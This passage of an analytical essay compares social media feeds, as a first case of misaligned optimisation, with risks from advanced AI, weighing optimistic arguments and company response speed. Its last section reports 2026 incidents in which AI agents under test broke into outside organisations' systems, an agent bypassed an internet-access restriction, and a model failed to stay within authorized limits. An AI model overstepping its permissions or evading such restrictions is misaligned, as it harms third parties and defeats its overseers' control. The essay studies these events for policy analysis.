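Another reply is that fixing feeds is, in one respect, harder than preventing the AI catastrophes that safety researchers fear most. "Make public debate work well" is very hard to specify, so repairing a feed may never be finished. "Don't do anything that nearly all humans would strongly dislike" is easier to define, and might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. If so, a poor record with feeds need not mean a poor record with more capable AI.

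### The optimistic lesson

One argument for optimism is that feeds, if they are the first trial of misaligned AI, did little measurable harm to most users. Some of the richest companies in history competed for attention for years, yet adults who left the resulting product felt only slightly better on average, and switching off X's ranking alone brought no detectable gain in wellbeing. Some teenagers may have suffered much more, and the effects on whole societies remain uncertain.

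Formation Research, which is concerned about feeds, admits that the evidence on whether they increase polarization is inconclusive. It suggests that the effect may always have been small, or that companies may have reduced it before most of the studies began. An optimist can accept either explanation. The second would mean that older feeds did increase polarization, but also that companies were able to reduce the effect.

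Companies did improve their proxies, as YouTube did when it stopped maximizing clicks. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) collects cases in which companies modified real recommender systems to serve human values. It appeared only two years after Vendrov and Nixon called for such work. Some of the changes increased retention, so companies had their own reasons to keep them.

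A critic of Christiano's slow-failure story argued that society would not need to get rid of a flawed but useful AI system if it could fix it, and gave the example of YouTube fixing a recommender that began by maximizing clicks. The critic was responding to people who fear that AI will become impossible to remove, and who sometimes ask us to imagine how hard it would be to ban social media. In the critic's view, the failure becomes permanent only if the AI systems seek power and resist repair. Christiano has agreed that this is the main way it would happen. Because feeds don't seek power, they can illustrate only the earlier stages of his story and can't show how likely AI systems are to resist repair in this way.

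*Critiquing “What failure looks like”*, a post by a writer who doubts those earlier stages, gives the example of the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented an efficient way to solve a large class of optimization problems. He used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he settled for common sense. The post argues that people usually try new methods on everything, quickly notice where the results are absurd, and stop before doing much harm.

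Dantzig could check his computer-generated diet before eating it, and the huge quantity of vinegar was an obvious mistake. A feed shows videos directly to each user, without anyone at the company reviewing the selection, and its mistakes are harder to recognize. If a viewer mildly regrets an evening of videos, it still looks like a success to the company because she kept watching.

The post also asked why the slow failure had left no visible trace by the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was already widespread. A commenter answered with Stuart Russell's claim that feeds change people to make them more predictable. Nobody has tested that claim directly, so feeds are weaker evidence of the failure than the commenter supposed. The gap between engagement and what Twitter users wanted from political posts is better evidence, though it is far from a catastrophe.

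In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the optimist a broader theory. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its use in products and its gradual adoption, and stresses that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. A company can release a new model in an afternoon, while a hospital may need years to reorganize its work around one. During those years, users can complain, courts can hear cases and companies can change the product. With feeds, legislatures passed laws and juries reached verdicts while the companies could still change the ranking whenever they liked.

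*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual effects do not make AI similar to earlier inventions, because the effects may be gradual only at first. It also rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Even if the effects remain gradual, that does not settle the dispute, because Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual change too. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether people will still be able to correct AI after years of depending on it.

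The essay also doesn't justify leaving present harms unaddressed. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, notes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. A person can think AI is a normal technology and still want the state to regulate feeds, as it regulates electrical wiring.

The last argument for optimism is that people are watching for harm from AI sooner than they did with feeds, as OpenAI's early research on ChatGPT's emotional effects suggests. This is probably partly because feeds taught journalists, legislators and the companies' own staff what to look for. But those lessons may not help with a different problem. People who learned from feeds to worry about time spent might not notice if an assistant made most of their decisions while taking up little of their time.

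### How fast did companies respond in 2026?

Clarke thinks governments might have acted together sooner on climate change if it had done its damage faster, but that if AI does its damage too fast, there could be no warning before the disaster. In 2026 several AI companies received serious but survivable warnings, which allow a rough test of how quickly the companies respond.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August, about five weeks after the attack, that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organizations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security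 efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The next response was faster and broader. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a restriction on its internet access. Within five days, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

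It is hard to think of a social media company that stopped improving its main product over a safety problem. Holding back a new AI model is expensive when competitors are releasing theirs, so decisions to do so count against the view that companies will never accept an expensive fix. They are also some evidence against the gradual scenarios' assumption of uninterrupted progress, although a delay of a few weeks does not disprove it.

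The comparison with feeds makes the AI companies look somewhat better than it should. The lag for feeds starts on the day Facebook made popularity ranking the default, while the AI companies' lag of weeks starts with an incident that somebody had already noticed. The companies also chose what to pause and when to restart. The second incident happened less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Meta's limits on political posts were voluntary too, and Meta later dropped them.

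Binding rules came more slowly. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), and nobody can enforce it in court. New York had passed a law on the most advanced models, effective January 2027. The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). As with feeds, legislatures needed years to compel the kind of action that companies could take within weeks when they wanted to.

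The companies probably acted quickly largely because the failure was a break-in, which has a date, a victim with every reason to complain, and computer logs of what happened. The harms in the slow-failure story lack all three. If years of relying on AI advice made people worse at deciding things for themselves, no company would discover the harm on a particular day, and no one could say which training run to stop.
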